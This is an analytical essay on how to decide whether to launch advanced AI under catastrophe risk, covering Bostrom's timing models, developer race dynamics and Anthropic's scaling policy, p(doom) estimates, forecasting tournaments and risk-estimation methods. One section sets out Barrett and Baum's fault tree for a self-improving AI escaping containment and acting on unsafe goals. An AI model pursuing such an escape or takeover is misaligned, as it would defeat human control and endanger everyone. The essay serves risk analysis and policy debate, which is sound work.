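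Bostrom models risk aversion with a concave utility function, in which each extra year of life adds less utility than the one before. The utility of x years is proportional to x^(1 − γ), and he sets γ at 0.26, a typical value in health economics that implies only mild caution. Without discounting, a person with this utility function and 40 years to live would accept a coin flip between dying now and living just over 102 more years. At 0.35, the highest value Bostrom tries, the person would accept the coin flip if the prize were about 116 years. Anyone who would refuse even that gamble is more risk-averse than any of his tables allow for, so his delays would be too short for them.

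The best launch date also depends on how many years a person has left, and 40 is only an average. In the undiscounted example, an immediate launch is best for someone with 10 years left, while a delay of nearly 15 years is best for someone with 60. Bostrom argues that old, sick and poor people generally have less to lose from the gamble and more to gain, and that many of them can't wait for better odds. A prioritarian, who gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off, should therefore usually favour an earlier launch.

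Prioritarians might reach the opposite conclusion if they think that a life of about 70 years is already full. On that view the old have little left to gain, and an early launch mainly endangers the young. Bostrom replies that extra years look unattractive now because old age brings illness and decline, which a successful launch would remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study shows that very old people value their remaining time, but not that they would risk their grandchildren's lives to get more of it. Bostrom accepts that concern for grandchildren could make a grandparent prefer a later launch.

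### Pausing at the last stage

Bostrom's more elaborate models separate the time spent developing the technology from a deliberate pause before deploying it. He assumes that safety research goes fastest just after researchers have a complete system to study, and slows down once they have solved the easier problems. On this assumption, the best plan in many scenarios is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for some months or a few years, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice to develop quickly depends on rapid safety progress during the pause, which nobody can observe until the system exists.

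One version adds safety tests. The developer starts with seven equally likely values for the risk, ranging from 1% to 99% and averaging 50%, and runs a test each time safety work has cut the risk by a fifth. A system with risk r fails its test with probability r. The average risk is 40% at the first test, and a pass lowers the developer's estimate to about 24%, while a fail raises it to about 64%. Launching after good results and waiting after bad ones then works better than any launch date fixed in advance. Bostrom says that testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to let the results change their decision.

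### Counting future generations

Bostrom adopts a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. He leaves the interests of possible future generations for later work, and says his results do not by themselves support any particular policy.

The choice of view greatly affects how much is counted as lost by waiting. A 2021 model by Binder, which Bostrom summarises, applies the same trade-off to humanity as a whole. Humanity faces a yearly chance λ of extinction from other causes while it waits, and the best time to launch is when the chance of success is growing proportionally at the rate λ. The risk at launch is then λ/(λ + r), which is Bostrom's formula with λ in place of m₀ and with m₁ set to zero. If λ is 0.1% and the risk from the launch falls by 10% a year, the launch should wait until the risk is about 1%. With the same rate of progress, Bostrom's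 model allows a launch at about 19%. The difference is mainly that Bostrom counts the deaths of 2.5% of people each year as the loss from waiting, while Binder counts a 0.1% yearly chance of human extinction.

Someone who cares about humanity's survival as well as their own life can add a value for that survival to the go/no-go model. If humanity will survive without a launch and the discount rate stays at 3%, a person who values that survival as much as their own remaining life should accept a risk of up to 28%, down from 44%. If they value it a hundred times as much, the limit is below 1%. The limit therefore stays high for someone who gives later generations a little weight, but not for someone who gives them a lot.

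### Growth as the benefit

In 2024, the economist Charles Jones studied a different benefit, economic growth. In his model, as Bostrom describes it, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends heavily on how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

How long the planner should run the AI depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. As an illustration, suppose the AI raises consumption by 10% a year at a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and that people keep the consumption they have reached when the planner switches it off. Running it a little longer is worthwhile as long as 10% more consumption is worth more than 1% of the value of being alive, so the planner should stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. Suppose the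 ratio is six today. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, the planner should run the AI for 40 years, at a total extinction risk of about 33%. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, the planner should stop after about four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4%.

According to Bostrom, the tolerable risk rises greatly once Jones assumes that the AI can also reduce mortality. People who are already rich gain little from consuming more, but they may still gain a lot from having more years to enjoy their wealth. The argument for accepting a high risk to gain economic growth is therefore weaker than the argument for accepting it to extend life, and evidence for one doesn't support the other. Jones had argued in a 2016 paper that as societies grow richer, it can become best to restrain growth or redirect innovation towards safety.

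### Objections to Bostrom's model

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects that Bostrom's paper leaves out the far future, which Bostrom's earlier work did much to make a central concern in ethics. He thinks the paper's stated limits let Bostrom disown a reckless recommendation that readers will still take from it. A defender can answer that philosophers often work out what a moral view implies without endorsing it, and that anyone who gives several views some weight needs to know what each implies. But Bostrom writes in the abstract that his models suggest high catastrophe probabilities "are often worth accepting", and a reader could easily miss that this applies only on a view that ignores future people.

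Haggstrom also doubts that a calculation in years of healthy life captures what people want. He guesses, without citing a survey, that most people would dismiss the question if asked what risk of an AI catastrophe they would accept in exchange for living to 1,000, instead of naming even 1%. Bostrom could reply that people may misjudge their own interests, but Haggstrom considers it paternalistic to override their preferences for that reason, and he points out that Bostrom's paper never discusses whether people would have to consent. Bostrom does consider people's concern for others, arguing that love for children and grandchildren favours a later launch, that love for parents and grandparents favours an earlier one, and that the two may roughly cancel out. This argument covers only living relatives, so it doesn't answer someone who wants humanity to continue.

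Another objection concerns a footnote in which Bostrom says that the probability of catastrophe can represent the expected fraction of people who die. Under that reading, the go/no-go model gives the same score to a launch with a 97% chance of killing everybody as to one that certainly kills 97% of people and lets the remaining 3% live for 1,400 years. One reader of the paper argued that almost everyone would find the certain killing abhorrent, and that the gamble is even worse for anybody who cares even slightly about later generations, because the surviving 3% could have descendants.

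A defender can reply that the go/no-go model only compares life expectancies and was never meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. There may also be a moral reason to prefer exposing everyone to a given risk of death over killing that share of people, because the killing leaves the survivors with everything and the victims with nothing. But this reason doesn't make up for the loss of all later generations if the gamble fails, and the model's score leaves out both considerations.

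The model also has no outcome worse than death. If a failed launch led to 1,400 years of life as bad as life after a successful launch would be good, the undiscounted limit would fall from 97% to just under 49%.

Finally, the go/no-go model leaves out the option of extending life without superintelligence. Better medicine would mean fewer deaths during a delay. If ordinary medical progress doubled average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 80, the best delay in the undiscounted example with a 50% starting risk would rise from 8.8 years to 19.4. Bostrom recognises this effect and recalculates his results for a sharp drop in death rates, but he doesn't estimate how likely such a drop is or include that probability in his main models. He thinks a large drop is unlikely to come quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then have to reach most of the world. That is a fair reason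 to doubt a breakthrough in the next few years, but a weaker reason to doubt one during a delay of a decade or more, when governments could also spend more on the research.

### "Someone else will build it"

In these models, one decision-maker chooses the launch date. In practice several developers compete, and each may think that rivals will build the dangerous system even if it doesn't. It then compares building the system with leaving rivals to build it.

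Suppose a careful developer believes that the risk of catastrophe is 20% if it abstains and its rivals carry on, 19% if it takes part and makes the field slightly safer, and 10% if every developer slows down. If success is worth 1 and catastrophe −99, as in the worked deployment, abstaining is worth −19, taking part −18, and a general slowdown −9. All three are worse than nobody building the system, which is worth 0. But the developer can't bring about a general slowdown by itself, so it compares −18 with −19 and takes part.

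If every developer believes that it is the careful one, they all do the same calculation and join the race. They end up with a 19% risk when they could have had 10%, even though each has applied the rule correctly. Each developer's calculation omitted the lower-risk option because it required the others to act as well.

How hard it is to reach the 10% outcome depends on what the developers want. Suppose that once all of them have slowed down, any one that speeds up again raises the risk from 10% to 11%, which lowers its own expected value by 1 unit. A developer that cares only about the risk will keep to the slowdown if it trusts the others to do so, and inspections could provide that trust. But if being ahead is worth 2 units to it in profit or influence, it will speed up even if it is certain the others won't. An agreement would then need both inspections and penalties that outweigh the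 advantage of breaking it.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a formal model of an AI race between two players, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The outcome depends on the capability gap, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and the uncertainty about whether there is a prize at all. There are four possible outcomes: both players pause, both race, both would like to pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader pauses while the laggard sprints. According to the article, greater perceived harm from a catastrophe ends the laggard's sprint in the model, but cutting off its supply of chips does not. A larger advantage for the winner leaves the least room for agreement. If so, a politician who says that whoever wins in AI wins everything makes a slowdown harder to negotiate.

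The argument for taking part also relies on a very small difference. If the careful developer's presence prompts its rivals to hurry, and the risk with it in the race is 21% instead of 19%, it should abstain. To know which figure is right, it must estimate how its own products, research and fundraising change other companies' behaviour. It has a commercial motive to believe that the effect is good, and the developers can't all be more careful than average. (The most optimistic developer may also go ahead when all the others would have held back.)

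### How developers have stated the argument

The AI developer Anthropic put a version of this argument into its safety policy in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, earlier versions committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced this commitment with plans for the company and more demanding recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic said it could not commit to following alone. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It said this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

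Anthropic's earlier policy aimed to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level, whatever other companies did. Under the revised policy, it considers how a pause would change the total risk from all developers. In the illustration, a developer with a fixed limit of 1% would have to stop at 19%, but one that compares 19% with 20% can continue. Anthropic also promised to publish the reasoning behind an expected-value judgement, in regular Risk Reports that explain whether it believes the benefits of its models to the world justify the risks.

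Anthropic said in its announcement, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that it had recognised from the start that one company might be unable to achieve some later safeguards, such as protection against misuse by governments, and had hoped that governments would have stepped in by then. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had abandoned a commitment not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. The two accounts are compatible, because dropping a promise can give outsiders less reason to rely on a company's next one even when the company had a good reason to drop it.

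In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that declining to build the technology either deprives humanity of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers, but that building it too fast is reckless. He proposed outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among developers in democratic countries, and then an attempt at global coordination. He thought that if this gave developers an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities, safety work in that time could greatly reduce the risk. In the terms of the illustration, he was arguing for the move from 19% towards 10%. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei also insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that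 developers needed to pace the frontier.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) argued that developers' choices change the odds of disaster, so AI development is not like a throw of dice with fixed odds. He described the idea behind Anthropic as a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company can make the total risk lower than it would be without that company. This reasoning would favor, for example, a 19% risk with the company over a 20% risk without it. As evidence, he wrote that other companies become more interested in a safety practice when recruits say they chose Anthropic because of it. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

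Anthropic announced some unilateral delays at the same time. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reported that it had also postponed training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei called this substantial in an industry where a few months often separate the leading American companies, and where Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind. Bostrom had described this kind of pause, in which a leading developer gives up part of its lead, as relatively attractive because it requires no new regulator and ends by itself when a rival catches up. The delay is evidence that a leading company thinks it can slow down a little while its rivals carry on, but it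 is much shorter than the extra year or two Amodei hoped to gain from coordination.

Critics dispute the baseline more than the arithmetic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable and that the race results from market incentives, which regulation can change. He adds that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. If the 20% depends on rules that governments could change and developers influence, a developer can't treat the figure as given.

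Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that other companies may copy Anthropic's good practices, but argues that Anthropic's effort to lead also pushes them to develop superintelligence faster. He considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, so he doesn't think spreading them is worth the acceleration. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence over its rivals but also accelerates the field. He also says that a company can lead by example to some extent from second place, which weakens the case for being in front.

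The geopolitical version of the argument requires a separate estimate of the harm a rival's lead would cause. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he finds the claim that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous "more asserted than demonstrated", and asks which capabilities the lead would involve, how large it would be and how long it would last. A developer that counts a rival's victory as a catastrophe in itself has to answer those questions before it can judge how much extra accident risk to accept to prevent that victory.

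## Where do the probabilities of an unprecedented catastrophe come from?

Bostrom's tables give a best launch date for initial risks from 5% to 95%, but a developer has to estimate the initial risk of its own system. There are no past cases to count, so people have asked individuals for their best guess, surveyed experts, held forecasting tournaments and tried to break the catastrophe into steps.

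### Individual estimates

People in the AI industry call a personal estimate of the chance of disaster a "p(doom)". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes it as a best guess and adds that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. Several well-known people have given high figures:

| Person | Estimate | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None stated |
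| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | Above 10% | AI kills all humans | Next decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | AI causes human extinction | None stated |
| Elon Musk | Up to 20% | "p(doom)" | None stated |

Amodei gave his figure of 25% at a conference when an interviewer asked for his p(doom), a term he said he hated. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), he also put the chance of things going "really, really well" at 75%. The two figures add up to 100%, with nothing left for mixed outcomes, so he was probably dividing the possibilities roughly into good and bad.

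Hubinger leads alignment science, research on making AI systems do what people intend, at Anthropic. He wrote "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" in a post supporting Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the company to warn about the danger. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes the post. GDN Online reports that Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low" but was worried about later systems that might improve themselves. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives the figures for Musk and for Hinton, a Nobel-winning AI pioneer.

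Outsiders can't easily tell how sincere such statements are. Coxon said executives sound calmer in public than in private, while critics say the companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and invite regulation that suits them.

The estimates also describe different events. Hubinger's covers the death of every human within ten years. Amodei's has no date and could include disasters that most people survive. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, argues that Hubinger's 10% gives a wild claim an air of scientific authority, but she changes his "next decade" to "by 2030". The change matters because a constant yearly risk that gives a 10% chance over ten years would give only about a 4% chance by the end of 2030.

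Extinction is a narrow definition of catastrophe. A 2026 article in Breakthrough Journal describes a RAND Corporation study that ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there aren't enough usable warheads, though such a war could kill hundreds of millions or even billions of people. A developer who counts such a war as a catastrophe needs to use a higher probability than the one for extinction and assign a separate value to the loss.

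Another reason a p(doom) can't simply replace p in the worked deployment is that Jeffrey's formula requires the probability of catastrophe given each option, while a p(doom) averages over everything that companies and governments might do. Suppose one person thinks the risk is 2% if developers are careful and 48% if they are reckless, and another thinks it is 23% and 27%. If they consider the two kinds of behaviour equally likely, both have a p(doom) of 25%, even though the first thinks care would remove almost all of the danger and the second thinks it would make little difference.

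Amodei made a similar point to CNN in September 2026. NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?* quotes him as saying that he used to give "unconditional probabilities" because they were easy to express, but that it was more illuminating to ask which paths go well and which go badly. He thought the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high" overall, very low on the right path and possibly above 10% on the wrong one. Separate estimates for each path are closer to what a decision requires, although "very low" could mean 1% or one in a million.

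### Surveys and weighted experts

A survey collects many people's estimates and usually reports their median or average. A prominent example is the AI Impacts Survey on Progress in AI. Critics have faulted it for non-response bias, which arises when the people who answer differ from those who don't (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*).

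This bias can be large. Suppose a questionnaire goes to 1,000 researchers, of whom 300 think the risk is 10% and 700 think it is 1%. The median of their views is 1% and the average is 3.7%. If 150 of the worried researchers reply but only 100 of the others do, the survey's median will be 10% and its average 6.4%. Sending the questionnaire to more people would not help if the same proportions replied. Averaging also can't remove an error that most respondents share.

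Analysts use structured expert judgement to find out which experts' answers deserve more weight. In Roger Cooke's method, an analyst asks each expert about quantities whose true values the analyst knows and the expert doesn't. For each quantity, the expert gives a median and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The analyst then scores each expert on calibration, which depends on how often the true values fall in each part of the range, and on informativeness, which is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and the analyst can exclude anyone whose calibration is too poor.

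With 20 test questions, a perfectly calibrated expert would have one true value below their range, one above it, and nine on each side of the median within it, for a calibration score of 1. An expert with five true values in each of those four places has half of them outside the range and scores about 0.0001. Suppose the first expert puts the risk from the worked deployment at 0.1%, the second puts it at 5%, and their ranges are equally narrow. The developer should withhold the system if it uses the simple average of 2.55%, but deploy immediately if it uses Cooke's weights, which give almost exactly 0.1%.

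The weights are useful only if experts who do better on the test questions also do better on the question that matters. An engineer who knows how often existing valves fail can probably make a useful estimate for a new valve. For extinction caused by AI, the available test questions might concern benchmark scores or the cost of computer chips, and an expert could answer these well without knowing whether a superintelligent system would attack people.

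### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In a forecasting tournament, participants compete to make accurate predictions. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because it takes so long to learn who was right and good short-term proxies for long-term outcomes are hard to find. Later that year, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that rewarded persuasion as well as accuracy.

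The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 experts, most of them in fields related to the risks, and 80 superforecasters, who had a record of accurate short-term predictions. They answered questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, explained their reasoning, and tried to change one another's minds over four stages of discussion.

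For questions that will not be answered soon, the tournament's organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting what other participants will forecast. If the others are all trying to find the truth, the best way to predict their answers should be to look for it too. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this works only if more effort brings people closer to the truth. They add that participants in a future tournament could copy the median forecasts from this one.

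The forecasts of human extinction from AI by 2100 were far apart:

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The AI experts' median forecast is 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. Both forecasts cover every AI system built this century. If a developer nevertheless used them as the risk from the single deployment in the worked example, it would withhold the system at 3% and delay it for a year at 0.38%.

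Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views. If the gap had come from facts that only one group knew, paying people to share their best arguments should have narrowed it. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that extend well beyond AI, so more discussion of the same kind is unlikely to produce an agreed number.

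By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. These covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall. This result gives no general reason to trust one group's long-term forecasts over the other's.

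The experts may have done better on AI. According to a machine-written summary on Longterm Wiki, domain experts assigned an average probability of 24.6% to the AI outcomes that occurred, while superforecasters assigned 9.7%. If these figures are right, superforecasters in particular expected slower progress than occurred. But a forecaster who underestimates how fast AI will improve can still be right about how dangerous it will be. Suppose a superforecaster saw a 20% chance of sufficiently powerful AI by 2100 and a 2% chance that it would then kill everyone, for an overall probability of 0.4%. If this forecaster became certain that the AI would arrive, the overall probability would rise to 2%, still below the AI experts' median.

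### Splitting a catastrophe into steps

Engineers who assess nuclear power plants have long used fault trees, diagrams that show how smaller failures could combine to cause a disaster. The disaster is at the top, and the events that could lead to it branch out below. An AND gate means all the events under it must happen, so the analyst multiplies their probabilities, each conditional on the events before it. An OR gate means any one of the events under it is enough.

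Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for a global catastrophe caused by an AI that repeatedly improves itself until it can dominate the world. The catastrophe requires six conditions: superintelligence is achievable through such self-improvement, someone builds the AI that starts the process, containment fails, the designers fail to give the AI safe goals, it doesn't develop safe goals by itself, and nothing deters it from acting on unsafe ones. Barrett and Baum didn't assign probabilities to these conditions because many were too uncertain to quantify without much more research.

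People who disagree moderately about how likely each condition is can disagree greatly about the chance of catastrophe. If a catastrophe requires six conditions and each has a 50% chance of holding given the earlier ones, the chance of catastrophe is 1.6%. At 80% each it is 26%, and at 90% each it is 53%.

Multiplying the overall probabilities of the steps can also give the wrong result if the steps are connected. Suppose half of all developers are careless and have a 90% chance of failing to contain the system and the same chance of failing to give it safe goals. The other half are careful and have a 10% chance of each failure. For a randomly chosen developer, each failure has an overall probability of 50%, which suggests a 25% chance of both. If the two failures are independent within each group, the correct figure is 41%, because careless developers tend to make both mistakes. The tree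 also covers only one route to catastrophe. A low estimate for self-improving AI leaves out the risk that terrorists will use an ordinary model to make a weapon.

Even so, a fault tree can be useful before anyone agrees on the numbers, because it shows which step two people disagree about and what early signs to look for. Barrett and Baum also included decisions that could affect the steps, such as setting up boards to review risky research or restricting an AI's contact with the outside world. If a precaution halves the chance of one step and leaves the others unchanged, it halves the chance of a catastrophe by that route. A developer can use such a tree to estimate the risk under each option, which a single p(doom) doesn't provide. An article in *Breakthrough Journal* is sceptical of p(doom) figures but also recommends examining the pathways to disaster and the assumptions behind precise-looking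 numbers.

A fault tree can contain only failures that somebody has thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) consider this the main obstacle to estimating the risks of advanced AI. Regulators who assess a new drug may not know how often it will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is and how much harm it does. With AI, some of the most serious harms may be ones that nobody has identified.

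Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write detailed stories of possible catastrophes and that insurance underwriters independently estimate how likely each one is and how much damage it would do. Decision-makers would combine the results, and the teams would repeat the process. Each round would add some events that no one had imagined before, so analysts would not have to rely only on past disasters. In the simplest calculation, the expected yearly loss is the average number of events per year multiplied by the average loss per event. An event that happens once in 50 years on average and costs $10 billion would have an expected cost of $200 million a year.

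The proposal builds on an American terrorism-insurance programme. In 2024, the programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta, and specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind. The exercise shows that underwriters can put a cost on something that has never happened. But the programme told them to assume that the bomb had gone off, so they didn't have to estimate how likely that was, which is the harder problem for AI. Each added detail also makes a scenario less probable, though it may make it more convincing. Keeping the underwriters independent of the people who write the scenarios could reduce this effect.

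### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic in only three ways: by citing past frequencies, a theory or personal judgement. They argue that none of these methods produces an estimate of extinction risk from AI that is reliable enough for public policy.

Estimating a probability from past frequencies requires a reference class, a set of earlier events similar to the one in question. Car insurers have a good reference class, and their risk estimates might vary by about 20% depending on the data set they use. Even for Greece's possible departure from the euro in 2015, which had no exact precedent, forecasters could look at failed negotiations or at countries that had withdrawn from treaties. For AI, people have suggested using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass casualties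 as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

A good theory can make up for a lack of precedents. Scientists can estimate the risk from very large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how the frequency of impacts changes with their energy. Nobody has a comparable model for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming it needs about as much as the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that assumption far weaker than anything in the asteroid model. The assumption also doesn't address loss of control.

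Without past cases or an established theory to work from, people who forecast extinction from AI rely on personal judgement. In "AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". They argue that a forecaster who relies on judgement still needs evidence or a theory and has merely avoided explaining it. They point out that participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament mostly supported their forecasts with speculation about what an AI might do, without using quantitative models. A good record on elections doesn't show that a forecaster can predict extinction, and whether any test could show this is a separate problem.

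They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Developers that want to release a product have an incentive to give low estimates, so whether an estimate is too high or too low may depend on who made it.

This is a strong argument against treating 10% as a measurement. It is a weaker argument that the risk is low, because a forecaster who says 0.1% has no better reference class than one who says 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor also limit their conclusion to public policy, where a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and they accept that forecasts may help companies with private decisions. But a company's private decision to deploy a system that could kill outsiders also affects the public. If the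 government must explain a 10% estimate it uses to justify a ban, the company seems equally obliged to explain a 0.1% estimate it uses to justify a launch.

### Price's reply

The philosopher Huw Price had already answered a similar objection in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which criticised a *Nature* editorial for dismissing talk of an AI doomsday. He argues that the worse a possible failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Institutions already adjust their standards in this way. An emergency department accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

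Price accepts that the probabilities for AI are rough, but he thinks this is normal in risk management, where probabilities are often contested and analysts have to extract them from experts' qualitative judgements. Doing nothing is also a choice, so when a decision can't be avoided, there is nothing better to use than these estimates. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather damaged the seals in its booster rockets. The engineers who had warned against the launch had no large set of trials to draw on. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while engineers put it at about 1 in 100. A manager who considered both figures worthless would still have had to decide whether to launch.

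Price shows that people sometimes have to act on rough probabilities, but not that any particular estimate is good. He adds that the probabilities claimed for an AI catastrophe are "very far from tiny", so the case for concern doesn't depend on multiplying a minute chance by an enormous loss. This won't persuade Narayanan and Kapoor, who deny that any evidence supports those claims. Price relies instead on expert opinion. He notes that many leading AI scientists share the concern, but acknowledges that others of similar standing do not.

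A sceptic can discount the experts heavily and still be left with a substantial risk. Someone who thinks there is one chance in ten that a 10% estimate is right, and that otherwise the risk is zero, should put the risk at 1%, which is the break-even probability in the worked deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor could object that the one in ten is just another guess. But someone who ignores the risk entirely is also guessing, since they must be confident that the true figure is very low.

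Price suggests commercial aviation as a guide to acceptable risk. It has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and he regards that rate as a very crude upper limit for AI that could threaten the species. In the break-even formula, a limit of 1 in 10 million implies that a catastrophe is about 10 million times as bad as success is good. That ratio, L, was about 0.03 in Bostrom's simplest model, so Price and Bostrom could agree on the probability of catastrophe and still reach opposite decisions. It is also easier to justify taking a risk seriously than to justify forbidding a deployment, because studying a danger usually requires a much smaller sacrifice than giving up the benefits.

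### Giving a range instead of a number

Someone can agree with Price that a decision requires probabilities and with Narayanan and Kapoor that the evidence doesn't support a precise one. They can express this position with an imprecise probability, which is a set or range of probabilities. Hubinger's "above 10%" is already imprecise, since it covers everything from just over 10% to certainty.

Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, use the example of an AI model that sometimes gives inaccurate information. An evaluator who isn't sure enough to say 40% could state a range of 25% to 50%, meaning that they consider an inaccurate answer at least as likely as two heads in two coin flips and at most as likely as heads in one flip. Wilson and colleagues recommend that assessors also explain what knowledge the range comes from and rate that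 knowledge as strong, moderate or weak. This would let readers distinguish between two developers who would both give 1% as a single figure. One with a million relevant tests might report a risk of 0.9% to 1.1% based on strong knowledge, while one with only its engineers' opinions might report 0.1% to 10% based on weak knowledge.

Sometimes a range of probabilities is enough to settle the decision. With the values from the worked deployment, withholding is best at every probability between 2% and 20%, so people who disagree about the risk within that range don't need to resolve their disagreement before they act.

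But the ends of the range are also judgements. Someone who can't choose between 1% and 3% may find it just as hard to say whether the range should stop at 5% or 8%. Using the spread of expert opinion doesn't solve this problem, because the tournament's quartiles for AI experts, 0.25% and 12%, leave out half of the experts, and the true risk could lie outside the whole group's estimates. A range from zero to 100% would be certain to include the true risk but would be useless for making a decision.

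If the developer in that example can't rule out any of its three advisers' estimates and adopts the whole range from 0.1% to 5%, deploying is better than withholding at the low end of the range and worse at the high end. The expected-value rule then doesn't determine which to choose, so the developer needs either better evidence or a rule designed for ranges of probabilities.

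## What if the risk calculation itself is wrong?

A developer that wants an estimate narrower than 0.1% to 5% will probably commission a risk assessment. Suppose the assessors put the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. The chance of a serious mistake in the reasoning behind that figure is usually far greater than that. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives a formula that accounts for the chance of such a mistake.

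### The argument-failure formula

Let X be the catastrophe and let A mean that the assessors' argument is sound. If X happens, the argument is either sound or flawed, so the probabilities of these two cases add up to the probability of X:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

Writing each part as a conditional probability gives:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The assessors have estimated only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if their argument is sound. In Ord and colleagues' example this is one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only one chance in a thousand of being flawed. The reader also thinks a catastrophe would be unlikely even then, and again says one in a thousand. The result is:

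P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The reader should therefore put the risk at just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. Almost all of that risk comes from the second term, so if the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 that the argument had been flawed. The same correction applies to a claim that catastrophe is impossible, because setting P(X | A) to zero does not change the second term.

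The chance that a risk calculation is flawed may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical journals which estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true error rate is probably higher, though it may be lower in physics than in medicine.

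Allowing for a mistake in the calculation raises a very low risk estimate. When the estimate is one in a billion, there is almost no room below it, and nearly any other value the reader might fall back on is larger. The same reasoning lowers estimates close to 100%. With a middling estimate, a mistake could just as easily have made it too high as too low.

In the worked deployment, suppose the adviser who said 0.1% has a 10% chance of relying on a flawed argument, in which case the risk would be 5%. The corrected estimate is 0.59%, and the best option changes from deploying to delaying. If the adviser who said 5% has the same chance of error, and the risk in that case would be 1%, the corrected estimate is 4.6% and withholding is still best.

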